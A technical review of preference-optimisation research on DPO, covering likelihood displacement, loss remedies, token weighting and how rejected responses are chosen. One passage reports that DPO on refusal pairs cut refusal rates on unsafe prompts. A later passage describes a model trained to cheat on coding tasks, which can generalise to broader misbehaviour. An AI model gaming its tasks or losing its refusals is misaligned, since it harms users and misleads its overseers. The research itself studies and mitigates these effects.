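The effect follows from the way a model turns logits into probabilities. A gradient step against one token lowers its logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and a step of size 2 pushes down the last. The logits change by +1.40, +0.40, +0.18 and −1.98, and the new probabilities are 0.874, 0.092, 0.033 and 0.0004. The top token gains 0.17, of which less than 0.01 comes from the rejected token and the rest from the two middle tokens, which the step didn't target.

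Training against an already improbable response therefore barely changes that response's probability but can� substantially change those of its neighbours. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, also links squeezing to "easy negatives". On pairs with such negatives, the loss is small, but the push against the rejected response can remain disproportionately large.

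Researchers disagree about whether squeezing also makes the chosen response less likely. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the two phenomena as one, traces them to updates that grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply, and proposes an optimizer that favours flatter regions. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, object that the chosen response can't become less likely in the setting Ren and Sutherland analysed, a linear model with one-token responses and a fixed internal representation of the prompt.

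Lowering the probability of the rejected token raises every other logit in proportion to that logit's token probability, and raising the probability of the chosen token lowers every other logit in the same proportion. These side effects cancel, so the chosen logit rises, the rejected logit falls and the rest stay the same. They cancel only while the two responses have the same preceding text. The chosen response never contains "It is Sydney", so nothing offsets the squeezing after those words. Squeezing can therefore change how the model continues after a wrong start, but it does not explain why the chosen response becomes less likely.

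### From "No" to "Yes"

Razin and colleagues named likelihood displacement and looked for the simplest case in which it occurs. They used statements from the Persona dataset, to which the model replies with a single token indicating whether it agrees. After one pass of SFT on the chosen tokens, they did ten separate DPO runs, each on one randomly selected prompt with one pair of tokens. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over the ten runs, and notable tokens whose probability rose.

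| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen | Gaining tokens, similar meaning | Gaining tokens, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Yes, yes | – |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | No | Yes, yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Yes, yes | – |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no, No | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes, Yes | – |
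| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Sure | Maybe, No, Never |

When the chosen response loses probability, Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In a benign case, "Yes" can lose probability to the same word with a space in front, which is a separate token in the vocabulary. In a catastrophic case, training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" reduced the probability of "No" to nearly zero and sharply raised the probability of "Yes".

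Displacement occurred even when a model with 8 billion parameters trained on one pair of single-token responses. Earlier papers had attributed it to limited model capacity, competition among many training examples, or long responses, but none of these applies in that case. Displacement also occurred without the SFT stage and with IPO instead of DPO.

Their explanation starts from the last step of the model's computation. The hidden state is a vector that summarizes the text so far, and each token in the vocabulary has its own output vector. A token's logit is the dot product of the two. A DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's output vector minus the rejected token's.

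An example with one-coordinate output vectors shows how this can help "Yes". The coordinate runs from negative to positive meaning, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. The direction from "Never" to "No" is +1, toward "Yes". Moving the hidden state one unit in that direction changes the logits by −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". This raises "No" relative to "Never", as intended, but raises "Yes" relative to both. Training also adjusts the output vectors, which raises "No" directly, so "No" becomes less likely only if the effect of moving the hidden state outweighs this. Subtracting two similar vectors removes what the tokens have in common, here their negative meaning, and the remainder can point in almost any direction.

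### How training to refuse produced fewer refusals

The same thing can happen with full responses. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests, though both already refused most of them. They sampled two responses from each model for each of a set of unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, and used a judge model to label each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it became the chosen response. Otherwise, a reward model picked between the two.

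After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. The pairs rewarded only refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop. The likely cause is that the models were already fairly safe, and for over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals. Training on such pairs is like training a model to prefer "No" to "Never", and it moved probability away from refusals.

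To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = H+·H− − |H+|²

H+ is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts the tokens of y+, and H− is the same sum for y−. The score has the same form as the gradient condition, an overlap minus a squared length, and a high score also predicts that the chosen response will become less likely. It takes much less compute because it needs only one forward pass per response and no gradients.

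They tested the score by using it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, taking groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and running DPO on each group separately. In every model tested, the chosen log-likelihood fell more in groups with higher scores. In the groups with the lowest scores, the chosen responses became more likely. Neither the number of edits between the chosen and rejected responses nor the similarity of their final hidden states predicted the fall.

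The raw score is biased upward for longer rejected responses, because nearly all hidden states in these models have positive dot products with one another and a longer response adds more terms. For the refusal data, Razin and colleagues therefore divided the score by length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rates. Adding an SFT term on the chosen response to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised the rates less.

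Discarding 95% of the data is a major drawback. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but when more was kept, the refusal rate fell again. The filter mostly removed pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals, and training on either group alone was enough to lower the refusal rate. A developer who already has refusal labels could remove these pairs without computing CHES scores. CHES should be more useful where no such labels exist, but the refusal experiment doesn't test that case, and it covers only two models from 2024.

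### When the fall is harmless, and how to tell

Some decline in the chosen response's likelihood is expected. Over responses sampled from the reference model, the average of log [p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)] equals −KL(p_ref ‖ p), which is zero if the policy hasn't moved and negative if it has. If SFT has already made the reference model imitate the source of the chosen responses, new responses from that source must on average become less likely as soon as the policy changes. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* recounts a version of this argument in which DPO inevitably lowers the chosen likelihood. That conclusion is too strong for a finite training set, because a model can memorize particular responses, and the low-scoring UltraFeedback groups are a counterexample.

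A fall in the chosen response's probability does no harm if the probability goes to responses that are at least as good, such as a different wording when a prompt has thousands of acceptable answers. Razin and colleagues infer from DPO's record in general instruction following that displacement is often benign there. It may even be desirable when both responses in a pair are mediocre and the model can do better than either. Displacement is more dangerous in refusal training and in mathematics, where only a few responses are correct and almost any displacement leads to a wrong one. It also matters when the chosen responses come from a much stronger model or a human expert and the developer wants the policy to reproduce them.

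Logging the two responses' gains separately, preferably on pairs held out from training, shows whether the chosen response is becoming less likely, but the total doesn't show which tokens are responsible. A fall of 3 spread evenly over 40 tokens lowers each token's probability by about 7%, which hardly matters. The same fall concentrated on "Canberra" would cut its probability to a twentieth of what it was. The largest single-token fall in each chosen response is therefore worth plotting alongside the total.

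These likelihood curves cannot show which responses became more likely. To find out, the developer has to sample answers during training and check them, by counting refusals on unsafe prompts or correct solutions to mathematics problems. In the SORRY-Bench experiment, the refusal rate showed the damage immediately, but the likelihood curves alone could not have distinguished it from a harmless shift between two polite ways of refusing.

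### Changing the loss

Three remedies work on whole responses. The most direct is to add an SFT term:

L = L_DPO − α log p(y+ | x)

DPO-Positive, from Pal and colleagues (2024), subtracts a penalty from the margin, but only when the chosen response is less likely than it was under the reference model:

L = −log σ(β × [m − λ × max(0, log (p_ref(y+ | x) / p(y+ | x)))])

Bounded-DPO, from Cho and colleagues, replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture, p_mix = λ p + (1 − λ) p_ref:

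L = −log σ(β × [log (p(y+ | x) / p_ref(y+ | x)) − log (p_mix(y− | x) / p_ref(y− | x))])

The table shows how each loss scores the two outcomes from the start of this section, in which the chosen response begins at a log-likelihood of −52.

| Loss (β = 0.1) | Chosen +2, rejected −5 | Chosen −3, rejected −10 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.403 | 0.403 |
| DPO with SFT term, α = 1 | 50.403 | 55.403 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 0.403 | 1.171 |
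| Bounded-DPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.568 | 0.815 |

All three remedies now favour the outcome in which the chosen response rises, but they do it at different costs.

**The SFT term** has a weight, α, that is hard to set. In DPO's gradient, the chosen response has a coefficient of β times the pair's weight, which is 0.05 at the start of training and shrinks as the margin grows. The SFT term adds a constant α to this coefficient, so at α = 1 it is already twenty times as strong as DPO's own push at the first step. In the gradient example, an α of 0.0125 is just enough to stop the chosen response from falling, and any α above 0.04 makes the rejected response rise too, because of the overlap. At α = 1, the rejected response would rise faster than the chosen one.

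That calculation covers a single step, and a long run can end differently. In the small Qwen experiment, DPO with an SFT term at α = 1 pushed the probabilities of the chosen responses toward 1 and those of the rejected responses toward 0, and moved the policy far from the reference model. Cho and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, which is unsurprising after 100 passes over 1% of the data. However, Bounded-DPO and DPO-Positive stayed close to the reference model under the same conditions.

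**DPO-Positive** changes the loss only when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was before training. This prevents a fall but doesn't push the probability higher, and the loss can still approach zero if only the rejected response becomes less likely. In a toy problem with four prompts and four possible responses to each, Cho and colleagues found that DPO-Positive barely raised the probability of one chosen response and let some responses from outside the pairs become more likely. On the small Qwen model, however, chosen responses did become more likely.

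**Bounded-DPO** limits how much the rejected response can add to the margin. However unlikely that response becomes under the policy, the mixture never falls below (1 − λ) times the reference probability, so with λ = 0.5 the rejected response can add at most log 2, or about 0.69. The same bound limits how far the chosen response's probability can fall. The bracket in the loss starts at zero and stays above zero as long as training on a single pair keeps reducing the loss, so with λ = 0.5 the chosen response can lose at most half of its probability. When many pairs share the same parameters, one pair's loss may rise while the average falls, so this limit is no longer guaranteed for each pair.

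The bound has a drawback that Cho and colleagues don't emphasize. The push against the rejected response fades as soon as that response becomes less likely than under the reference model. Once its log-probability is 5 below the reference value, the push is less than 1% of what DPO would apply at the same weight. That is a small drop for a response of several hundred tokens, and a single token can cause it. From then on, the method is close to SFT on the chosen response with a changing weight.

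Cho and colleagues compared the methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on IFEval, a set of 541 instructions for which a program can check whether a response complies.

| Method | Qwen 0.5B, IFEval | Qwen 7B, IFEval | Qwen 0.5B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with SFT term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

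Bounded-DPO scores highest in every comparison, but only by small margins. Each score comes from a single run, and with 541 prompts the standard error of a score near 70% is about 2 points, which is more than the gap between the best and worst methods at 7 billion parameters. The order of DPO and DPO-Positive also reverses between the two model sizes. The results are consistent with a small benefit from keeping the chosen response from becoming less likely, but they don't establish which method of doing so is best.

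### Weighting individual tokens

A rejected response usually contains much that is right. "It is Sydney." goes wrong at one token, and a rejected proof may go wrong at one line, but DPO pushes down the log-likelihood of the whole text. GAW-PO, the method of Dutulescu and colleagues, gives each rejected token t a weight w_t:

L = −log σ(β × [log (p(y+ | x) / p_ref(y+ | x)) − Σ w_t d_t])

Here d_t is the token's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. The token's weight depends on how much its gradient overlaps with the gradient of the chosen response or with the average gradient of all chosen responses in the dataset, whichever overlap is larger. Dividing this overlap by the largest absolute overlap in the response gives a number s between −1 and 1, and the weight is σ(−s). A token whose gradient points the same way as the chosen response's therefore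 gets a low weight.

In the gradient example, suppose the rejected response has two tokens that contribute +6 and −1 to the overlap of 5. Without the dataset average, their weights are 0.27 and 0.54, and the weighted overlap is 1.07. The chosen log-likelihood then rises by 4 − 1.07 = 2.93 instead of falling by 1. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies a related idea to reinforcement learning, using a score to identify harmful tokens before an update.

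Dutulescu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about 209,000 pairs and tested it on 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, code and question answering. GAW-PO averaged 41.99 and DPO 41.02. GAW-PO's lead was largest on a set of hard reasoning tasks (49.81 against 45.45) and on one of the coding tests (24.78 against 21.36), while DPO scored higher on a test of graduate-level science questions (33.26 against 29.76). The comparison is not quite fair, since GAW-PO used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and DPO used 2 × 10⁻⁶. When both used 10⁻⁵, they performed similarly at high values of β.

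At a low β of 0.002, DPO lost almost all of its performance, while GAW-PO reached its best average, 47.82. This result may also depend on the learning rate, since Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best DPO results for one model at β = 0.003 with learning rates of 10⁻⁶ or less.

Part of the benefit comes from weaker penalties. The weighting formula caps each token's weight at 0.73, and the mean was 0.489, so GAW-PO roughly halves the penalty on the rejected response. Dutulescu and colleagues isolated this effect by giving every rejected token a weight of 0.489, which scored 45.73 at β = 0.002. Random weights scored 44.46. A uniform reduction therefore accounts for most of the recovery from DPO's collapse, and choosing each token's weight adds 2.09 points. This gain was largest in code, where one test rose from 62.40 to 75.35, and there was none in mathematics.

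Computing the weights took 63 GPU-hours, compared with about 40 for a training run, though a developer can reuse them in later runs on the same data. The evidence for GAW-PO is benchmark scores, which don't measure the likelihood of the chosen responses, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from less displacement.

TAB-PO works on the other response. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TAB-PO*, designed it for extracting structured records from text, where the chosen and rejected outputs can be almost identical and one label may decide which is right. There the margin can grow while the model becomes less likely to produce the correct label. They keep the DPO loss and add an SFT term that applies only to chosen tokens with a probability below a threshold τ:

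L = L_DPO + λ × average of −log p over the chosen tokens with p < τ

In "It is Canberra.", the token probabilities are 0.5, 0.9, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.95. With τ = 0.6, the extra term covers only "It" and "Canberra" and equals (0.69 + 0.92)/2 = 0.80. It leaves out the full stop, which the model already predicts well. This avoids some of the over-training that a plain SFT term can cause, but an uncertain token isn't always important. The term includes "It", for example, even though "The capital is Canberra." would be just as good an answer.

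Fodeh and colleagues tested six Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on two extraction tasks, one with clinical messages and one with scientific abstracts. They measured F1, which combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items found. TAB-PO raised F1 over SFT alone by an average of 3.84 points on the clinical task and 5.77 on the scientific one. It beat the best of six other preference methods in 39 of 42 comparisons. Plain DPO sometimes did worse than SFT alone. On the clinical task, it lowered the main label score of the smallest Qwen model from 73.40 to 68.30, while TAB-PO raised it to 78.76.

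Some of the competing methods may have had poor settings. IPO, for instance, fell from about 79 to 12.75 on the clinical labels with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which looks more like a failed run than a fair measure of the method. The six competitors also don't include DPO with an ordinary SFT term, the comparison that would best isolate the value of the threshold. But Fodeh and colleagues report that scores drop when τ is too high or too low. A very high τ turns the extra term into ordinary SFT on nearly every token, so the drop at high τ is some evidence that concentrating on the uncertain tokens helps.

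## Choosing pairs and measuring what the rejected response teaches

A developer can also change the pairs instead of the loss. The chosen responses in a preference dataset are usually good material for SFT, so training on them alone would probably produce part of the improvement seen after DPO. To measure that part, researchers change, corrupt or remove the rejected responses and keep everything else the same.

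### Varying one response at a time

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, collected five responses to each prompt and used a reward model to rank them as best, high, medium, low and worst. They then ran DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had already been through SFT. In one set of runs they used the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one, and in another they kept the worst response as the rejected one and varied the chosen one. The table shows their results on 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, averaged over three runs. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

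| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 63.4 | 76.9 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 63.3 | 76.7 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 63.7 | 77.0 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 |

Changing the chosen response from best to low lowers the AlpacaEval 2 score by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected response from worst to high lowers it by only 2.9. On a smaller set of 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2, the corresponding ranges are 5.7 and 1.7 points. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen response dominates, and the AlpacaEval scores support them. They also say that performance follows no steady trend as the rejected response changes in quality. That is true of two other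 benchmarks they used, but all three scores in the table fall slightly every time the rejected response improves.

A worse rejected response also widens the quality gap within the pair, which many developers try to maximize. Pan and colleagues tested the effect of the gap alone by keeping the chosen responses identical and swapping the rejected ones. In one dataset, widening the average gap in reward score from 1.92 to 3.54 raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 31.6 to 33.0. In another, widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 raised the score from 28.4 to 29.2. Using better chosen responses with a similar gap raised the score by 7 to 9 points. The usual advice to pick the pair with the largest gap therefore probably works mainly because such pairs tend to have better chosen responses.

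However, reward scores don't capture everything about a rejected response, and which model wrote it can apparently matter more than how bad it is. When Pan and colleagues mixed in rejected responses sampled from the model they were training, as 10% of the data, AlpacaEval 2 rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with no change in the average quality of the chosen responses. That 4.9-point gain is larger than the whole range from worst to high in the table. With low-quality chosen responses, the same change added only 1.9 points.

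### When DPO becomes supervised fine-tuning

Pan and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for the importance of the chosen response. It concerns a form of online DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the policy generates new rejected responses throughout training. If β times the margin is small, every pair has a weight of about one half, and the average gradient of the loss is roughly

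−(β/2) × [average of ∇ log p(y+ | x) − average of ∇ log p(y− | x)]

The second average is over the policy's own samples. Each response y appears with probability p(y | x), so the average is the sum of p(y | x) × ∇ log p(y | x), which equals the sum of ∇p(y | x). The probabilities always add up to one, so their gradients add up to zero. The rejected responses drop out, and what remains is the SFT gradient on the chosen responses. A more exact approximation adds a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

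L ≈ (β/2) × [−average of log p(y+ | x) + (β/2) × KL(p ‖ p_ref)]

In the Australian example, if the model answers "Canberra" 40% of the time, then 40% of the rejected responses are right, and the loss lowers the probability of those too. Over many samples, the effects on right and wrong answers cancel out.

Developers who can check answers would normally throw away the pairs with a right answer on the rejected side, and then the balance is gone. The same identity shows what replaces it. Let c be the probability that the policy answers correctly. Then

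c × (average gradient over right answers) + (1 − c) × (average gradient over wrong answers) = 0

where each gradient is that of the answer's log-likelihood. On average, and with equal weights, pushing against the policy's own wrong answers is therefore the same as pushing toward its own right answers, with a relative strength of c/(1 − c). This is 0.67 when the model is right 40% of the time and 0.05 when it is right 5% of the time. Filtered rejected responses from the policy strengthen what it can already do, so they have little to offer on problems it almost never solves.

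Pan and colleagues tested the unfiltered case by comparing online DPO with SFT on the same chosen responses. On UltraFeedback, SFT scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and online DPO scored 37.6. Ordinary DPO with the worst responses as rejected had scored 36.5, so SFT alone achieved 97% of ordinary DPO's gain over the starting model. Across two datasets and five benchmarks, online DPO beat SFT in nine of ten comparisons, and eight of those nine leads were smaller than a point.

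The 97% applies only to AlpacaEval. After SFT, the model scored 61.6 on MMLU and 74.1 on IFEval, both slightly below the starting model, while ordinary DPO raised the scores to 64.8 and 77.4. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, SFT scored 57.1 and ordinary DPO 62.2. These results suggest that the rejected responses contributed more than the paper concludes.

### Taking the contrast apart

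The most complete set of controls comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which examines whether a model can notice interference with its internal state. The researchers add a vector representing a concept such as "bread" to the model's activations and ask whether it detects an injected thought. The score is the detection rate with an injection minus the false-report rate without one. A model that can't tell the difference scores zero, and a negative score means it reports injections more often when there are none.

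The SFT checkpoint of OLMo-3.1-32B scored −11.5 percentage points. The researchers trained it further with LoRA under several conditions, for one pass over 5,000 preference pairs. The shuffled run presumably assigned the chosen and rejected labels at random, and the reversed run swapped them.

| Condition | What it isolates | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | The full method | +14.4 ± 1.6 |
| DPO without a reference model | The role of the reference model | +12.8 ± 2.1 |
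| Different margin loss with a KL penalty | Whether the exact DPO formula matters | +14.3 ± 1.6 |
| Shuffled DPO | Whether the labels must be right | +0.6 ± 2.8 |
| Reversed DPO | The direction of the preference | −21.8 ± 3.2 |
| SFT on chosen | The chosen text without a comparison | −13.5 ± 3.6 |
| SFT on chosen with a KL penalty | Whether staying near the old model is enough | −15.6 ± 3.6 |
| SFT on rejected | The rejected text without a comparison | −16.2 ± 3.6 |

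Every run that compared correctly labelled responses gave the model some ability to detect injections, and none of the SFT runs did. The reference model and the exact loss made little difference. SFT failed even with a KL penalty, so DPO's advantage can't come merely from limiting how far the model moves. The content of the pairs mattered surprisingly little. Training on any one subject area gave between +3.8 and +14.9, and no single area was necessary.

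Shuffled DPO is the most informative control because it uses the same kind of loss and the same texts but has no consistent direction. Its score is indistinguishable from zero but 12 points above the SFT checkpoint, so part of the change from −11.5 to +14.4 may not depend on correct labels. A model that stopped claiming to detect anything would also score zero.

These runs don't show whether the rejected response has to be a realistic answer. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this on programming problems in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*. They first trained Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on correct solutions from GPT-4o, then ran DPO on 24,248 new problems. Each pair had a correct GPT-4o solution as the chosen response and a program that failed at least one test as the rejected one. They scored each model by the share of its programs that passed the tests on 5,000 held-out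 problems, with four attempts per problem.

For each model size, they compared several substitutes for the failing programs:

- **No rejected response.** SFT on the chosen solutions alone.
- **Gibberish.** Meaningless text of the same length. At 14 billion parameters and above, this did about as well as SFT. At 7 billion it did somewhat better.
- **Programs for other problems.** Real failing code, paired with the wrong prompt. This beat gibberish at every size, by up to 1.28 points.
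- **Scrambled programs for other problems.** The same tokens in random order. This also beat gibberish at every size, by up to 0.73 points.

A difference of 0.73 points is close to the smallest that 5,000 problems can detect, but it had the same sign for all four models. So a rejected response can help even when it contains no mistake relevant to the prompt. Cai and colleagues attribute this to structure typical of code. That seems plausible, but it leaves unclear what exactly the model learns from a scrambled program.

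Kolář (2026), in *Emergent Alignment*, reports another case in which SFT was not enough. He trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model to cheat on coding tasks, which can make a model behave badly in general. During training, a frozen copy of the model reviewed its outputs for ethical problems. Each output that failed the review became a rejected response, paired with an ethical alternative as the chosen response. Kolář added the DPO loss on these pairs to the SFT loss at a weight of 0.1. The trained model scored 91 on alignment, compared with 85 without the DPO loss. Attempts to steer the model with SFT alone, without negative examples, "were not successful".

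This evidence is weak because Kolář reports the failure in a single sentence without scores, and a six-point difference means little when the judge model gave 85 or 90 to some responses he considered harmless. It agrees with the introspection experiment, though.

These results mostly don't conflict with those of Pan and colleagues, because the two studies tested different things. Pan and colleagues mostly varied how bad the rejected response was, whereas the introspection researchers removed it. Having a rejected response can be necessary even if its exact quality hardly matters. The studies also measured different outcomes. AlpacaEval rewards answers that resemble good answers, which SFT directly teaches a model to produce. The introspection score depends heavily on not making false reports, and a set of good answers may contain no examples of false reports. These differences don't obviously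 explain why training on rejected responses should improve scores on a multiple-choice test like MMLU.

The two easiest controls use existing data. SFT on the chosen responses shows how much the comparison with rejected responses adds, and DPO with random labels shows whether any improvement depends on which response is labeled as chosen.

### When the rejected response acts during training

A comparison of finished models can't show when the rejected response has its effect. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, studied this by splitting the DPO gradient into its chosen half and its rejected half. They let the fully trained model answer held-out prompts and called these answers endpoints. Then they went back to earlier checkpoints and calculated whether a small step along each half would make the endpoints more likely:

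score = ∇L_end · ∇L_half

L_end is the negative log-likelihood of the endpoints, and L_half is the loss for one half. A positive score means that half moves the model toward its final answers. Because gradients add, the scores do too, so if the chosen half scores +5 and the rejected half −2, the whole step scores +3. The score tracked the actual one-step change almost perfectly.

When Pythia-2.8B was trained on UltraFeedback, the chosen half moved the model toward the endpoints for new prompts from the same dataset, and the rejected half had no clear effect of this kind. For prompts from a different dataset, HH-RLHF, the chosen half at first pushed the model toward the endpoints and the rejected half pushed it away, but these effects reversed later in training. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar reversal. In PPO and another reinforcement learning method, the negative updates pushed the model away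 from the endpoints throughout training.

An endpoint is just what the model ends up saying, so moving toward it isn't necessarily an improvement. Wang and colleagues therefore removed each half during the period when its score was negative. Win rates fell in both cases, so each half was still useful while it pushed away from the endpoints. Wang and colleagues compare this role to regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training signal too closely.

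They then built a version of DPO that changes the balance over time:

L = 2(1 − λ) × L+ + 2λ × L−

L+ and L− are the losses for the chosen and rejected halves. λ rises from 0 to 1 during training, and λ = 0.5 gives ordinary DPO. The version with rising λ had a higher AlpacaEval win rate than DPO on Pythia-2.8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3 8B, averaged over three runs each.

These findings are hard to reconcile, because removing the rejected half early lowered the win rate, but the new schedule also removes it at λ = 0 and did better. The schedule doubles the weight of the chosen half at that point, which may explain the difference. The win rates also weren't corrected for length, so longer answers could account for some of the gain.

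### Making the difference smaller

A developer can keep DPO from learning irrelevant differences in length, tone or layout by making the chosen response a revision of the rejected one. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure for this called CLAIR. The developer samples an answer from the model to be trained and uses it as y−. A stronger model then receives the prompt and this answer, with instructions to improve its clarity, correctness and engagement while changing as little as possible, and its revision becomes y+. In one example, the answer says that two of the five restaurants in a table are in Paris, and the revision corrects the number to three and keeps the answer's outline.

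They applied this to 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo revising responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model being trained. The two responses in a pair shared 43% of their distinct tokens, compared with 39% for two samples from the Llama model, 24% when GPT-4 Turbo wrote its own answer from scratch, and 18% for existing UltraFeedback pairs. The revisions are only a little closer to the originals than a second sample would be, so "minimal" understates how much they change.

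The dataset in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses from scratch serves as a control, because those responses come from the same strong model but lack the close contrast with the rejected ones. CLAIR gave the best results of the four datasets, which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute mainly to the contrast. Their best model improved by 7.65% on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark whose rankings agree well with human judgments, and closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo. That model was trained with a loss that controls the chosen and rejected likelihoods separately, so these are not results for plain DPO.

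Jiang (2025), in *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*, starts from an existing pair instead. In the "bridging phase," an editing model receives both responses and changes the undesirable parts of the rejected one, using the chosen one as a guide. Suppose the rejected response is "It is Sydney." and the chosen one is "Canberra has been the seat of government since 1927." The editing model would produce "It is Canberra." This replaces the original chosen response, and DPO can then train on "It is Canberra." against "It is Sydney." The editing model doesn't need to supply the correct answer itself, because the original chosen response contains it.

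Only the editor reads the two responses together, carrying information from one to the other while the developer prepares the data. During training, the policy still computes a separate likelihood for each response. Jiang's full method also gives more weight to the tokens that differ, and he reports that the combination improves performance on question answering and mathematics.

Very similar pairs are also the most likely to lower the probability of the chosen response, so a developer who uses either procedure should monitor that probability.

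### Selecting pairs from existing responses

Revision costs a call to a strong model for every pair. If several responses to each prompt already exist, the developer can look for two that are close in wording but far apart in quality. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, score a possible pair with

DCRM = (σ(r) − 0.5) / (e + d + 1)

Here r is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's, e is the number of token edits that turn one response into the other, and d is the absolute difference between their log-likelihoods under the reference model. A pair with r = 1, e = 20 and d = 4 scores 0.231/25 = 0.0092. A pair with r = 2, e = 300 and d = 40 scores 0.381/341 = 0.0011. The first pair scores about eight times higher, although its reward gap is half as large.

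Huang and Goyal compared pairs from different sources, using a reward model to label responses as chosen or rejected in all but one case. The table gives their results for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. DCRM values are dataset averages in scaled units, and AlpacaEval scores are length-corrected win rates.

| Source of the pair | DCRM | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | – | 14.15 |
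| Both from the model itself | 7.53 | 22.80 |
| Both from Gemma 2 9B | 3.15 | 24.57 |
| Both from Mistral 7B | 1.68 | 19.43 |
| One from Gemma, one from Mistral | 1.17 | 20.01 |
| The same pairs, with Gemma's response always chosen | 0.44 | 10.31 |

The last two rows contain the same text, and their labels differ in only about 30% of the pairs, but the score falls by half, to below where the model started. Huang and Goyal found that models trained on the fixed labels picked up stylistic habits such as emojis. A developer who assumes the stronger model's answer is always better should check how often that is true.

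Across all the datasets the researchers built, DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the reward difference alone and −0.51 and −0.55 for the two distance measures. DCRM therefore predicts results a little better than any of its parts alone. To select training pairs, they scored every possible pair among the available responses and kept the one with the highest DCRM. For the Llama model's own samples, this reduced the average edit distance from 434 to 356 tokens and the reward difference by about 15%. They report better benchmark results in all the settings they tried.

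A weakness of the formula is that it adds edit distance, measured in tokens, to a difference in log-likelihood. In the paper's datasets, edit distance was between 2 and 13 times as large as the log-likelihood difference, so it dominates the sum. Short responses also need fewer edits, so selecting pairs by DCRM may favour them.

### Who should write the rejected response

Cai and colleagues found that failures from smaller models worked better as rejected responses than the model's own failures, even though the latter are the mistakes it actually makes. In the programming experiments, all 18 combinations of a student model and a smaller source beat rejected responses from a model of the student's own size, whether that model generated them before or after training on the GPT-4o solutions. With a 3-billion-parameter source, a 14-billion-parameter student scored 3.1 points higher on code and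 1.9 points higher on mathematics than with the untrained student's failures. When they mixed sources for the same student, its score rose from 59.73% to 63.28% as the share of rejected programs from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model increased from zero to 100%. Generating the responses with smaller models took between 0.9% and 50.1% of the usual compute.

Their explanation is that a student trained on correct solutions tends to produce near misses, which are likely under the reference model and leave little to contrast. To test this without changing the source, they sampled eight failing programs per problem and scored each by its average log-likelihood per token under the reference model. They built datasets that favoured either the less likely or the more likely programs, and kept a problem only if the selected programs passed the same fraction of tests and had nearly the same length.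 With a 1.5-billion-parameter source, training on the less likely programs gave a score of 63.14%, compared with 61.88% for the more likely ones. The less likely programs gave the best result for every source.

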